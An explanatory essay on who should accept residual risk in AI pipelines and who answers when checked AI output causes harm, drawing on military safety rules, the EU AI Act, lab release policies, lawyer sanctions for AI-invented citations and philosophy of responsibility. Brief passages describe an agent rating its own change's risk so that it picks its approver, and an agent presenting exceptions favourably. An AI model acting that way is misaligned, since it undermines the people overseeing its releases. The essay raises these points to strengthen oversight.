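| High | The acquisition executive of the service or of the whole department | Yes |
| Serious | An official at the level of program executive officer | Yes |
| Medium or low | The program manager | No |

In the Air Force, the middle rank received a new title on 4 July 2026, according to AFACPO's *Transition from Program Executive Officers (PEOs) to Portfolio Acquisition Executives (PAEs)* (2026).

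The lead engineer must document the acceptance before anyone is exposed to the hazard. The users' representative speaks for the people who will operate and maintain the equipment. Forbes (2015) explains in *ESOH Risk Management for Fielded Systems* that the representative has a veto because those people will be exposed to the danger, while the officials buying the equipment will not. The representative must also be equivalent in rank to the person accepting the risk, which makes it harder for a general to pressure a junior officer into agreeing.

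A weakness of ranked schemes is that whoever rates the hazard also determines who decides. An engineer who rates a serious hazard as medium keeps the decision with the program manager and avoids having to persuade the users. Coding tools that let an agent approve low-risk changes have the same problem. If the agent that wrote a change also rates its risk, it can in effect choose who approves the change.

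The military rules also had trouble with hazards that engineers discovered after equipment was in service. Read literally, the rules required either that a very senior official accept the risk immediately or that a whole fleet of aircraft be grounded. Forbes describes the Air Force's September 2015 solution, which required a program manager who found a new high risk to notify both the acquisition executive and the users' commander within 24 hours. Unless either of them objected, the notice created an interim acceptance that typically lasted several days. During that time, the program manager had to warn the units using the aircraft, look for quick ways to reduce the danger, and prepare a full request.

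Under that policy, the senior officials could accept a risk by saying nothing. This is about the closest any of these rules comes to automatic acceptance, but a named manager had to start the process, and the acceptance soon expired.

By contrast, ISO 14971 (ISO, 2019), the standard for medical devices and medical software, has the manufacturer, which can be a company, judge whether the residual risk is acceptable. The manufacturer must set objective criteria for this judgment, but the standard doesn't prescribe an acceptable level, partly because doctors, patients and governments value the same risk differently. ISO confirmed the standard without revision in March 2025.

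According to Medical Device HQ's *Policy for establishing criteria for risk acceptability according to ISO 14971:2019*, top management must define the policy used to set the criteria. Manufacturers had often misunderstood the standard's previous edition and supplied only a grid of severity against likelihood. A grid isn't enough in the European Union, where the law also requires manufacturers to reduce risks as far as they can without worsening the balance of benefit and risk. Under a similar rule, an insurer with a 1% limit on defects and a 0.9% defect rate would still have to add a cheap check that would halve the rate.

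BSI's *Overall residual risk and the new ISO 14971* explains that manufacturers must also assess the total of the risks they have accepted individually, because several small risks can combine into a large one. They write down the method and criteria in advance and weigh the total against the device's benefits. If the total is too high, they must add safeguards, change the design, restrict who may use the device or, failing that, abandon it. If they go ahead, they must tell users about any significant residual risk, so a doctor can choose a different device for a particular patient. An insurance customer normally has no such choice, and may not know that a model summarised the claim.

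Article 9 of the European Union's AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system, such as one that screens job applicants, to manage its risks for as long as it is in use. The provider must test the system against measures and thresholds chosen beforehand, and reduce the risks until it can judge the remaining risk acceptable. The article doesn't specify which person in the company makes that judgement. Article 14 requires the system to be designed so that the people overseeing it in use can understand its limits, resist automation bias, override its output and stop it. For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features, two people must generally confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

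Article 14 therefore keeps people in charge of how a system is used, but doesn't settle who approves its release. Neither article binds companies yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems. These duties will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by other EU safety laws.

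### Automated evidence and human decisions

FedRAMP, the US government's programme for assessing cloud services, lets many agencies rely on one assessment of a service instead of each doing its own. It has gone further than most in automating evidence. Its 20x scheme, which began in 2025, replaces much of the written documentation with machine-readable evidence that software can check repeatedly.

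An agency can reuse the evidence under the scheme, but the NIST guide says its own authorizing official must still accept the risk to the agency's information. The official should consider how old the evidence is and whether the agency will use the service under the conditions in which the provider tested it. A company that buys a ready-made AI pipeline could follow the same rule and treat the vendor's test results as evidence for its own decision.

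AI developers also have people decide whether to release their models. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, staff write reports on a model's dangerous capabilities and the safeguards against them. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the reports and makes a recommendation. The chief executive or a designee then decides whether to release the model and accepts any residual risk. The board can reverse the decision. In 2025, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, since revised, required similar reports and gave the final decision to the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer, who had to inform the board.

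These procedures make clear who decided. But the people who accept the risk work for a company that profits from the release, while much of the harm from a dangerous model would fall on outsiders. Neither procedure gives those outsiders anything like the veto that the US military gives its users.

### Whether a model could accept the risk

The first argument for letting a model accept the remaining risk is speed. If a payment service is charging customers twice at three in the morning and an agent has a tested repair ready, every hour spent waiting for a manager to wake up costs customers money. A model could check the test results against the company's policy and release the repair within minutes. It could also apply the same standard to every release, whatever the time or day.

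Dautovi and Wu's raters and METR's maintainers made inconsistent judgements, which suggests that human judgement is a low standard for comparison. Neither study tested decisions to accept risk, but there is little reason to expect managers to make those much more consistently.

The best reply is that consistency helps only if the standard is right. Managers who weigh a missed exclusion differently will be too lenient in some decisions and too strict in others, while a model that gives missed exclusions too little weight will make the same mistake every month. Correcting the model once would fix every later decision, which is harder to do with a group of managers, but somebody would first have to notice the mistake.

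Supporters of delegation can also argue that human approval is often a formality. A manager who approves hundreds of changes a week can't have examined them, and may add nothing except a name to blame. This is true of many approval steps, but a company can also respond by requiring fewer signatures and preparing people better for each one. Under NIST's approach, an official approves a whole system and the conditions for running it, and software can then handle much of the routine monitoring.

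Opponents of delegation argue that accepting a risk means deciding whose losses count. When the insurer releases summaries with 52 defects, it saves the cost of more checking, but some customers may lose valid claims. Evidence about the summaries cannot determine how to weigh the insurer's savings against those customers' losses.

A model might weigh customers' losses more fairly than a manager whose bonus depends on costs, which is a good reason to ask a model for its opinion before signing. But if the model made the decision instead, someone at the insurer would still have influenced how much a customer's loss counted by writing the model's instructions. That choice would be harder to see and challenge than one a manager made openly.

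The next objection is that somebody must be answerable. Stanford Law School cites a principle that every output of an AI system should be traceable to an appropriate responsible party. A supporter can reply that the company remains answerable whichever employee or program approves the release, and can cite Jarmak's warning that naming a person who had no real control only creates a scapegoat. The supporter is right about scapegoats, but accountability can also improve the decision. A manager who expects the board to ask why nobody tested scanned documents has a reason to request that test before approving the release.

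Delegation may also let the producer approve its own work. Sion and April argue that a person must decide both whether the written standard captures what people need and whether to tolerate the risks that the final report lists as unverified. If the agent that built the software makes either decision, they say, it is again certifying its own work.

This argument rules out the builder but not every other model. A separate model with its own instructions, and no reward for approving, would avoid the problem as stated. But if a team under deadline controlled that model, the team could reword its instructions or try several models until one agreed. Teams can also look for a compliant manager, but a manager can refuse and complain to someone senior. A company that used a model in this way would at least have to keep the team from choosing or configuring it.

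A model would also have few accepted standards to apply. Stanford Law School points out that no industry standard defines a sufficient satisfaction score for software like StrongDM's. Either a model or a manager would have to invent a standard to decide whether 99% was enough, but customers and regulators can demand reasons from the manager and hold the company to them.

### Setting a limit, applying it and making exceptions

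Much of this disagreement comes from treating acceptance as a single decision, when a company has to make three: it sets a limit on the risk it will take, applies that limit to each release, and decides what to do when a release exceeds it. The arguments about whose losses count mainly concern the limit and the exceptions, while those about speed and consistency mainly concern applying the limit, which happens far more often.

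Suppose the insurer's executives allow software to release the next batch without human approval when the latest random audit of 300 summaries found no more than two defects. A simple program can apply this rule. By approving the rule, the executives accept in advance the risk of every batch released under it, so the program only carries out their decision.

They should therefore see how often the rule gives the wrong result before they approve it. If the true defect rate is 0.54%, an audit of 300 finds 1.6 defects on average, and the batch passes in about 78% of months. The rule would therefore stop an unchanged pipeline in about 22% of months. If the defect rate doubles, the batch still passes in about 37% of months. The executives could reduce both errors with a larger audit, and they might change the limit after seeing these numbers.

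The rule also covers only the conditions the executives had in mind. If they approved it when 9% of the documents were scans, they did not knowingly accept the risk of a month when 30% were. The program should stop and request approval when the mix of documents or a model version changes, and the rule should expire after a fixed period.

If the pipeline doesn't change, the insurer would still fail an audit two or three times a year. Each time, someone will want an exception and will probably have a good explanation of why that month was unlucky. If the claims manager always agrees, the limit has no effect. A company can guard against this by sending requests for exceptions to someone more senior than the person asking, and by counting the exceptions. Frequent exceptions suggest that the limit is wrong or that people are ignoring it, so the executives should review it.

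A model can collect the facts for an exception and set out the arguments for and against it. It shouldn't grant one, because that would overrule the people who set the limit and decided that the model should not handle such cases alone. Training an agent to finish its task may also bias it towards presenting the exception favourably.

Emergencies such as the double charges at three in the morning are harder, because nobody may be available to grant an exception. The Air Force's interim acceptance suggests a compromise. People at the company could decide in advance to let software release a repair that hasn't passed every check, but only if the fault is already harming customers and the team can undo the repair. The software would immediately notify two named people, either of whom could reverse the release, and the permission would lapse after a few hours unless one of them extended it.

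### Whether more reading is worth the cost

Before accepting the 52 defects, the claims manager can ask what it would cost to remove more of them. Suppose that one defect in 20 leads to a loss of $20,000 and the others do no harm. On average, 2.6 of the 52 defects cause a loss, so the expected harm is

52 × 1/20 × $20,000 = $52,000 a month

Having people read all 9,552 summaries takes 796 hours, which costs $47,760 at $60 an hour. If the readers catch 70% of the defects, they prevent 0.7 × $52,000 = $36,400 of harm. By this calculation, reading the summaries costs $11,360 more than it saves, so it is cheaper to release them unread.

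That conclusion is fragile. Reading would break even if the average loss were about $26,200 instead of $20,000, or if readers caught 92% of the defects. It would also nearly break even if 68 defects escaped each month instead of 52, as would happen if the correlation between the two models' misses were 0.6 instead of 0.4. The manager doesn't know the true number, and a year of audits might only narrow it to between about 29 and 86 a month. The harm that reading would prevent could then be anywhere from $20,000 to $60,000, so even a year of careful auditing may not establish whether reading pays for itself.

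Some months will also be much worse than the average. If the losses occur independently, about one month in 20 will have six or more of them, totaling at least $120,000. The expected harm over a year is $624,000. A claims manager who may approve spending of up to $60,000 could sign each month's batch without exceeding that limit, although nobody at that level would normally be allowed to risk $624,000. Makers of medical devices have to add up their accepted risks for a similar reason, and the insurer should base its signing limits on the annual total.

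The manager could also have readers read only the 448 repaired summaries, which would cost about $2,240. About 45 of those repairs failed. If the defects in these summaries are as harmful as the others, the readers would prevent about $31,000 of harm, so reading the repaired summaries is worthwhile whatever the manager decides about the other 9,552.

So far the calculation has treated every loss alike. If a summary omits an exclusion and the insurer pays a claim it didn't owe, the insurer loses the money, and it may reasonably prefer that loss to a larger bill for reading. But suppose the summaries invent exclusions, and staff refuse valid claims because of them. Customers now lose the $52,000. Reading would cost the insurer $47,760 and save it nothing, so the insurer would make more money by leaving the summaries unread, even if each mistake cost a customer $1 million. The insurer therefore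 can't judge whether the risk is acceptable by calculating its own profit.

The insurer could instead count every dollar equally, whoever loses it. Reading then costs $11,360 more than it saves, as before. Counting equally is more defensible, but skipping the reading still gives the whole saving to the insurer and the whole loss to two or three customers a month, who never agreed to the arrangement. Losing $20,000 also hurts a family far more than it hurts an insurance company. If the manager counts each dollar a customer loses as worth $1.32 of the insurer's money, reading saves more than it costs.

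The insurer might offer to compensate the customers instead. Repaying all of them would cost $52,000, while reading everything and repaying the customers affected by errors the readers missed would cost $63,360. Compensation would be better for everyone if the insurer could find the customers. But a customer who receives a confidently worded letter citing an exclusion may never learn that the policy doesn't contain it.

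It would be cheaper to check only the claims that staff plan to refuse, where the mistakes hurt customers. Suppose there are 600 that month. Reading the policies and summaries behind them at five minutes each takes 50 hours and costs $3,000. If all the invented exclusions that matter are among them, readers who catch 70% would prevent $36,400 of harm, the same as if they read everything. Even at 20 minutes each, which is more realistic for a long policy, the check costs only $12,000.

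The calculation supports not reading every summary, but it gives little reason to accept all 52 defects. When customers bear the loss, the insurer should first take the cheap precautions that protect them. It should also give someone who represents customers a say in accepting the remaining risk, as the military does for its users. The representative could be an ombudsman or a consumer panel, and would need the power to object before the release.

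### What a sign-off should record

The sign-off should let a stranger reconstruct what the accountable person knew and decided. For the insurer's November batch, it might contain the following.

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Scope | The 9,552 summaries that passed both reviewing models, for use by claims staff only. The 448 repaired summaries have their own record. |
| Evidence | The versions and settings of both models, the 45 of 50 planted defects they caught, and the 20 defects that auditors found in 3,600 summaries over the past year |
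| Not verified | Handwritten notes on scanned pages, and how many defects the auditors themselves miss |
| Estimated risk | Between 29 and 86 defective summaries, with an expected loss of $29,000 to $86,000 |
| Who bears it | The insurer, if it pays a claim that the policy excludes. The customer, if staff refuse a valid claim. |
| Decision and reasons | Release, on condition that a person checks every planned refusal against the policy. Reading everything would probably cost more than it saved. |
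| Objections | The customers' representative asked for the check on refusals and then agreed. |
| Expiry | 31 December |
| Conditions for withdrawal | Five or more defects in an audit of 300, a change to either model, or scans making up more than 15% of the documents |
| Signed by | The manager's name, the largest risk the manager may accept, and the evidence the manager opened |

Software can fill in most of this table, probably with fewer copying mistakes than a busy manager would make, but the manager should personally write the decision and the reasons for it. A manager who can't explain in two or three sentences why the estimated risk is tolerable isn't ready to sign.

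The entry listing what nobody verified needs the most care, because people tend to keep it short. In the sample report by Sion and April, the open question about administrators' access had disappeared by the time of release. To prevent this, software can copy every open question from the original standard into the sign-off and block the release until a person has answered each one or accepted it as a stated risk.

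The conditions for withdrawing approval should be easy to measure and unlikely to be met by chance. If the defect rate stays at 0.54%, an audit of 300 will find five or more defects only about 3% of the time, so that result is a good reason to stop. The record should also name someone who can withdraw the approval without the agreement of whoever signed it.

Withdrawal must cover decisions staff have already made. If an audit in mid-December shows that the November summaries are much worse than expected, the insurer must be able to find every claim that relied on one. Each claim file should therefore record which summary staff used and which sign-off covered it.

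## Who answers when a checked output causes harm

Suppose the insurer learns in December that one of its November summaries contained a made-up exclusion for flood damage, and that staff refused a customer's valid $20,000 claim because of it. The sign-off names the manager who released the batch. But a court deciding who must pay the customer and a professional board deciding whether to take away a licence consider different facts, and they can blame different people.

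### Signatures that carry a duty

Under Rule 11 of the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a lawyer who presents a filing certifies, after a reasonable inquiry, that its legal arguments have a basis in the law. The lawyer vouches for having checked the arguments but doesn't guarantee that they are correct. A lawyer who reads a case carefully and misunderstands it may have complied, while one who cites an invented case without looking it up has not. In *Fivehouse v. U.S. Department of Defense* (2026), a judge in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of North Carolina held that a lawyer is responsible for the authorities in a brief "regardless of how they came to appear" there.

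Using a second AI model to check the output doesn't satisfy the duty. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *A federal judge sanctioned a Cherry Hill attorney for filing a brief* (2026) describes a lawyer who had one chatbot write a brief and asked another to verify the citations. The judge fined him $5,000, having already fined him $2,500 over earlier briefs.

A lawyer also can't satisfy the duty by passing the work to a colleague. In *Kevin Leiske et al. v. Robert Gregory Kidd et al* (2026), Vice Chancellor Will of Delaware's Court of Chancery applied the court's own version of Rule 11 to a brief that a lawyer had revised with AI. The lawyer blamed an oversight in a paralegal's review. The vice chancellor replied that counsel cannot fulfill the duty by relying on a paralegal, "much less on an artificial intelligence program".

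An engineer's seal works similarly. US engineers may seal only plans that they prepared or directed, and the seal makes them personally responsible for the design. In 1981, two suspended walkways collapsed in a Kansas City hotel and killed 114 people. The steel fabricator had proposed hanging the lower walkway from the upper one instead of from the ceiling, which doubled the load on the upper walkway's connections. The engineering firm approved the drawings without calculating the effect. The engineers argued that fabricators customarily design such connections, but in *Duncan v. Missouri Board* (1988) a Missouri appeals court upheld the loss of two engineers' licences. One of the two had sealed the plans but left the detailed work to the other.

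Auditors promise less, giving only "reasonable assurance" that a company's accounts contain no material misstatement, which is a high level of confidence but not certainty. In Europe, the lead auditor signs in his or her own name. In the United States, the firm signs but must name the lead partner in a public filing. If auditors miss a fraud, regulators examine whether the partner planned and supervised the work properly, so a missed error alone doesn't prove misconduct. Auditing is the closest model for a manager who signs for 9,552 summaries, because the lead auditor also relies on samples and other people's work.

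### How judges divide blame among lawyers

Several people often sign the same work. In November 2026, a federal magistrate judge in Delaware ruled on a brief that cited authorities invented by AI. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reports that the judge found that three lawyers had broken the rules of professional conduct but imposed $3,000 sanctions on only two. The third was local counsel, a member of the local bar who works alongside lawyers from elsewhere. He said he had received the filing at the last minute, but he took responsibility for its errors.

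The judge therefore treated breach and punishment separately. Late delivery did not clear local counsel of the breach, but it and his willingness to take responsibility may have helped him avoid a fine. Letting lateness excuse the breach too would be risky, because lawyers could then protect each other by sending briefs too late for anyone to read. A manager who receives a release an hour before the deadline is in a similar position, and can refuse to sign.

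Other judges have been harder on local counsel. The Volokh Conspiracy (2026) reports that a judge in Oregon ordered one local counsel to pay $14,205.66, or 15% of the other side's costs and fees. In a Mississippi case, two local counsel had no part in creating the false citations. According to Rock Fusco & Connelly's *Federal Judge Penalizes Attorneys for Filing AI-Generated Fake Citations*, the judge still fined them $1,000 each for signing and removed all four lawyers from the case.

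The most detailed division of penalties comes from Kansas. In February 2026, the U.S. District Court for the District of Kansas found that all five lawyers for a patent company had broken Rule 11 by signing filings with fabricated authorities. The judge imposed a $5,000 fine on the lawyer who had used ChatGPT without checking its output, according to ip fray's *Patent lawyers slapped with $12,000 fine for AI-generated submissions*. Two other lawyers were fined $3,000 each, a third $1,000 and the last nothing, according to Law360's *4 Attys Sanctioned Over AI Hallucinations In Legal Brief*. The judge varied the penalties but treated each lawyer as fully in breach, regardless of how many others had signed.

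How far this responsibility extends is still disputed. ComplexDiscovery reports that the District of Columbia's highest local court wrote that "every firm attorney who signed the brief bears some responsibility", and that one of its judges immediately urged a narrower reading. Supervisors can also breach their duties without drafting anything. The New York State Bar Association's *Beyond the Mirage* describes a New York case in which a junior lawyer used AI to write an argument and never confirmed that it was valid. Her supervisor said he did not know how to use AI, but both lawyers and their firm had violated the duty of competence.

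Will's court must hold a law firm jointly responsible for its lawyers' violations unless there are "exceptional circumstances". Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* reports that Will decided in November 2026 that the firm's AI policy and its training of more than 200 employees met that test. The lawyer who signed, who chaired the firm's AI subcommittee, had to pay $2,500 himself. His first correction had removed the quotation marks from the false quotations but left the false accounts of the cases.

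### Refunds and withdrawn reports

Consultants usually do not certify their work to a court or regulator, so a client who receives a bad report has to rely on the contract and the firm's concern for its reputation. In 2025, Deloitte Australia agreed to repay the final instalment of a contract worth about A$440,000 with the country's employment department. Deloitte's report, which reviewed a computer system that helps to penalise jobseekers who miss their obligations, cited academic works that did not exist and included an invented quotation from a court judgment.

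Christopher Rudge, a researcher at the University of Sydney, found the errors after the department had published the report. One clue was a book attributed to a colleague who had never written it. Deloitte disclosed in the corrected version that its team had used an OpenAI model, and the department said that the recommendations had not changed. That may be true, but a reader can't easily judge recommendations when some of the evidence cited for them doesn't exist.

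EY Canada and KPMG withdrew reports in 2026. A withdrawal stops new readers from relying on a report, but it doesn't compensate anyone who has already acted on it. If a firm publishes a report as free publicity, no client can demand a refund, and the main penalty is embarrassment. A refund returns some of the price, which may be far less than the harm, and consulting contracts often cap what the client can recover beyond that. A firm faces neither embarrassment nor a refund until somebody notices the error.

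### Negligence and the cost of precautions

People harmed by someone else's mistake can often sue for negligence. They generally have to show that the defendant owed them a duty of care and failed to take reasonable care, and that this failure caused the harm.

The American judge Learned Hand set out a way to think about reasonable care in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). A barge had broken loose in New York harbour and sunk while its attendant was ashore. Hand wrote that the owner's duty depended on the probability P that the barge would break away, the loss L if it did, and the burden B of adequate precautions. Leaving out a precaution is negligent if

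B < P × L

This version misleads when a precaution removes only part of the risk. Having people read every summary would cost the insurer less than the $52,000 of harm it expects each month, so the insurer seems negligent for not doing it. But readers would miss some defects, and the reading would cost more than the harm it prevented. A court should compare the cost of a precaution with the harm it would prevent. The insurer could then defend not reading every summary, but it would struggle to defend skipping the much cheaper check of the claims it planned to refuse.

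Courts rarely have such numbers, and juries seldom do this arithmetic.

In *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, Htin raises a problem specific to AI. If a hospital buys a tool because it detects patterns in scans that doctors can't see, a doctor can't verify its output by looking, however hard they try. B is then effectively infinite, and the formula gives no guidance. Htin would instead define B as the cost of particular steps, such as designing the screen around what people can notice and training staff on how the tool fails. Under this proposal, a developer that followed a recognised risk standard would have initial evidence of reasonable care, and one that couldn't show this would be presumed negligent after an unexplained harm.

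Htin may overstate the difficulty. A hospital can test the tool on old scans for which a biopsy later settled the diagnosis, and B is then the cost of the test. Following a standard may also become mere paperwork. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), Hand found tugboat owners at fault for not carrying working radios, which would have brought storm warnings, even though radios were not yet standard equipment. He reasoned that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution. An insurer therefore can't rely solely on arguing that its competitors use the same two models.

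### The EU's new Product Liability Directive

In the EU, people injured by a defective product do not have to prove that anyone was careless. The new Product Liability Directive applies this rule to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and expressly covers software, including AI systems, whether customers install it or use it online. Free and open-source software is exempt if its developers supply it outside any commercial activity.

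Claimants must normally prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. The directive makes this easier with several presumptions, which the manufacturer can try to rebut. A court must presume that a product is defective if the manufacturer fails to disclose relevant evidence when required, if the product does not meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of damage, or if it obviously malfunctions in ordinary use. When technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court must also presume the defect, the causal link or both, but only if the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely. Htin's summary omits this last condition.

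A manufacturer can defend itself by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. Proving that the defect arose after the sale is generally not a defense if the defect came from an update under the manufacturer's control or from a missing security update. If a defective component makes the whole product defective, the component's maker can also be liable, and the victim can claim the full amount from either company.

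The directive would do little for the insurer's customer. It covers death, injury, property damage and data loss, but not purely financial loss, and it excludes some property and data used for work. It also doesn't count information as a product, so it probably doesn't cover the summary, though it does cover the model that wrote it. A patient whose infusion pump gives an overdose because of AI-written code would have a much better claim. The European Commission proposed a separate directive to help people sue for negligence involving AI but abandoned it in 2025, so those claims still depend on national law.

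### What a record of checks can prove

In a negligence case, a detailed record made before the harm can be a defendant's best evidence. The insurer could use such a record to show that it had measured its models' catch rates, compared the costs of further checks and sent planned refusals to a person. Without a record, managers would have to persuade a court that they had thought about all this at the time.

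The same document can help the other side. If the sign-off lists handwritten notes as "not verified", and the model invented the flood exclusion from a handwritten note, the customer's lawyer can argue that the insurer knew about the danger. A log of approval times can show that a reviewer spent 40 seconds on a 60-page policy. Some companies may decide it is safer to write less down.

This is usually a bad decision. A record that lists an unverified risk and a good reason for accepting it is consistent with reasonable care, whereas an empty one looks like indifference. A company that keeps no records may also be unable to rebut the directive's presumptions. In her July order, Will demanded a timeline of who had entered the prompts, the instructions to the paralegal, the research tools used, and whether a lawyer had read the cited text. A lawyer who had done the checking and kept notes could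 have answered in an hour.

The record matters less when liability doesn't depend on care. A manufacturer that tested a pump for a thousand hours is still liable if the pump was defective and injured someone, although the test results may help it argue that the pump wasn't defective. An internal decision to accept a risk also can't take away a customer's right to sue, since the customer never agreed to it.

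Sullivan & Cromwell could show that it tracked its lawyers' AI training, but the training had not prevented the false citations. In Will's case, the firm avoided a penalty because of similar evidence, even though its procedures had failed in the same way. Judges may reasonably give firms credit for trying, since this encourages training, but a company shouldn't treat that credit as evidence that its checks work.

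### When responsibility goes missing

Philosophers have worried that in some cases nobody may be to blame. Andreas Matthias gave the best-known argument in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004). He wrote that people are responsible for what a machine does only if they know enough about its behaviour and can control it. The maker of an ordinary machine can predict what it will do, and an operator who ignores the manual takes over the responsibility. But a machine that learns keeps changing its behaviour in use, so neither the maker nor the operator can fully predict or control it. Matthias concluded that society must either stop using such machines or accept that nobody can justly be held responsible for some of the harm they do.

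The most persuasive reply is that people can be responsible for a risk without predicting the particular accident. Nobody at the insurer could have foreseen that a model would invent this exclusion for this customer, but the manager had an estimate of 29 to 86 defects a month and released the batch anyway. Similarly, a driver who speeds past a school and hits a child is responsible even though he couldn't have known which child would step out. The reply is weaker when people had no reason to expect the kind of harm that occurred.

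*Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, 2021) distinguishes between having nobody who deserves blame, nobody who can explain what happened, and nobody with a duty to prevent it. A company can address the last two in advance by naming an accountable person and keeping good records. Even if nobody deserves blame, the customer still needs the $20,000, and a court can order a company to pay without finding a culprit.

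Dennis Thompson's *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980) describes a different difficulty, which he called the problem of many hands. So many officials contribute to a government decision that it is hard to say who is responsible for the outcome. Thompson rejected blaming whoever is at the top, because that ignores what subordinates knew and did. He also rejected blaming the whole organisation, because that lets every individual off. He preferred to judge each official by what that person contributed, and to accept excuses such as ignorance or compulsion only when they are genuine. He did not accept the excuse that somebody else would have done the same thing.

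Helen Nissenbaum extended the idea to software in *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996). She added three more obstacles: people treat bugs as inevitable, they blame the computer, and software companies claim ownership of their products but disclaim liability for them. One of her main examples is the Therac-25, a radiation machine that gave several patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. Programming errors, missing hardware safeguards, poor testing and a slow response to complaints all contributed. Nissenbaum recommended clearer standards of care and strict liability for software sold to the public, which the new directive partly provides.

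Thompson's method can be expensive because an investigator has to reconstruct what each person knew. The investigator may also find that everyone made a small, forgivable mistake and that these mistakes together caused a disaster. Strict liability avoids the inquiry by making the company pay, but a company that sees the payments as a cost of business may never find out which decision to change. The two approaches therefore work better together.

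### When the nearest person takes the blame

Madeleine Clare Elish worried more about the wrong person being blamed than about no one being blamed. *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) compares human operators to the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the driver. Operators who had only limited control take the blame, which protects the technology and its makers. One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where a valve stuck open while a light on the control panel made it appear closed. Early accounts put much of the blame on the operators who had relied on the light.

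Htin applies the idea to the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The car's software never classified her correctly. Prosecutors charged the safety driver with negligent homicide, while Uber reached a civil settlement with the victim's family. Htin argues that people can't stay alert while passively watching a system that nearly always works, so a law that requires them to stay alert demands something they can't do.

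But the driver had been streaming a television programme and later pleaded guilty to endangerment. Even if the job was impossible, the driver still did it badly. If courts excused every operator of an automated system, operators would have less reason to use the control they have. Elish's argument is strongest as a warning to investigators to look beyond the last person who touched the controls.

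It also doesn't fit most of the lawyers above. In the California and Louisiana cases, each lawyer could have opened the cited decisions but chose not to read even his own brief before filing. The Delaware local counsel with a last-minute filing comes closer to fitting, though he could probably have asked for more time or declined to sign it.

### One invented exclusion, followed through the pipeline

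A fuller version of the insurer's case shows where these accounts disagree. One vendor's model writes a summary that invents the flood exclusion, and a second vendor's model reviews the summary and passes it. An employee then has to compare it with the policy before the insurer refuses the claim. A proper comparison takes 20 minutes, but the claims manager has set a quota of 30 an hour, or two minutes each. The employee has complained about this in writing, but approves the summary, and the customer loses $20,000.

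The insurance policy is a contract, so the insurer owes the customer the money regardless of who made the mistake. This is the easiest claim to bring, because the customer needs to show only that the policy covers the flood. The insurer can try to recover its loss from either vendor. That would be difficult under terms like Cursor's, which make the vendor's customer responsible for evaluating the output, unless the vendor had promised a certain accuracy.

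If the customer also sues for negligence, the quota becomes the main issue. Giving the reviewer 20 minutes for each of 600 planned refusals would take 200 hours instead of 20 and cost an extra $10,800. Suppose a two-minute reading catches 20% of the invented exclusions and a 20-minute reading catches 70%. The extra time would then prevent another $26,000 of the $52,000 in expected harm, which is more than it would cost, so the quota fails Hand's test.

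The customer would also have to prove that the quota caused this particular loss. Out of 100 invented exclusions, a quick reading misses 80. A slow reading would catch 50 of those 80, assuming it also catches everything the quick one does. More time would therefore have had a 62.5% chance of saving the claim, which is enough where the court's test is "more likely than not". If a slow reading caught only 50 of the 100, it would catch just 30 of the 80 that a quick reading misses. The chance would then be 37.5%, and the customer could lose on this point even though the quota would still be unreasonable.

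| Account | Who answers for the refused claim |
|---|---|
| The insurance contract | The insurer, in full |
| A duty like Rule 11, if one applied | The manager for the release, and the reviewer for any false certificate of having read the policy |
| Negligence | The insurer, as the employer of the manager who set the quota |
| The EU directive | Nobody, because the loss is purely financial |
| Matthias | Perhaps nobody, for an invention that no one could predict |
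| Thompson | The manager most, the reviewer a little, and anyone at the vendors who hid a known weakness |
| Nissenbaum | The vendors and the insurer, none of whom may plead that software always has bugs |
| Elish | The manager and the system's designers, although the reviewer is likely to get the blame |

Most of these accounts hold the manager more responsible than the reviewer, and the written complaint is an important reason. It shows that the reviewer recognised the problem, told the person who could fix it, and had little power to do more. Without the complaint, the manager could claim not to have known that two minutes was too short, though anyone setting a quota ought to time the task first. The reviewer would still deserve some criticism for certifying a comparison they never made. They could have honestly recorded "two-minute reading, policy not opened", which might also have led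 someone to stop the refusal.

The vendors are harder to judge. If the second vendor told the insurer that its model couldn't read handwritten notes, the insurer chose to rely on the model anyway. If the vendor knew and didn't tell the insurer, it would be among the most responsible parties under Thompson's approach, regardless of the contract.

### Whether an AI system could answer for itself

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a chatbot on the airline's website gave a customer wrong information about refunds for bereaved travellers. The Canadian tribunal that heard the dispute said the airline had in effect suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this and ordered the airline to pay about C$800.

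The idea deserves a better defence than it received in that case. Companies have no feelings, but they are legal persons that can own property, make contracts and pay damages. Christian List argues in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (2021) that AI systems can be agents in much the same sense as companies, and could in principle bear responsibility too. A law could require each autonomous system to carry insurance or hold a fund, so that victims could claim directly from the system without finding the person at fault. The European Parliament suggested in 2017 that the Commission consider this kind of legal status for the most sophisticated robots.

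The money would still have to come from people or companies. Bryson, Diamantis and Grant warn in *Of, for, and by the People* (2017) that owners could use such legal persons to shield themselves from liability. A vendor could give its model a fund of $100,000, let it approve millions of payments, and leave victims with nothing once the fund ran out. Compulsory insurance for the vendor would give victims the same protection as a fund without limiting the vendor's liability.

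Paying is also only part of being answerable, which Bovens defines to include explaining one's conduct and facing consequences. A model's explanation may not describe what produced the output, and imposing consequences on a model is a bigger problem. A company can retrain or withdraw a model that approved a bad release, which may prevent the next error, but this is closer to repairing a machine than to holding someone to account. It is also unclear which system to hold accountable when a thousand copies are running and the vendor replaces them all the following month.

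Future systems might have lasting identities, goals of their own and something to lose, which would weaken the objection about consequences. But making such a system answerable would not release the people who chose to rely on it. A company is liable for its employees' negligence at work even though they are responsible adults, and a manager who gives a capable employee an impossible quota still has to answer for it.
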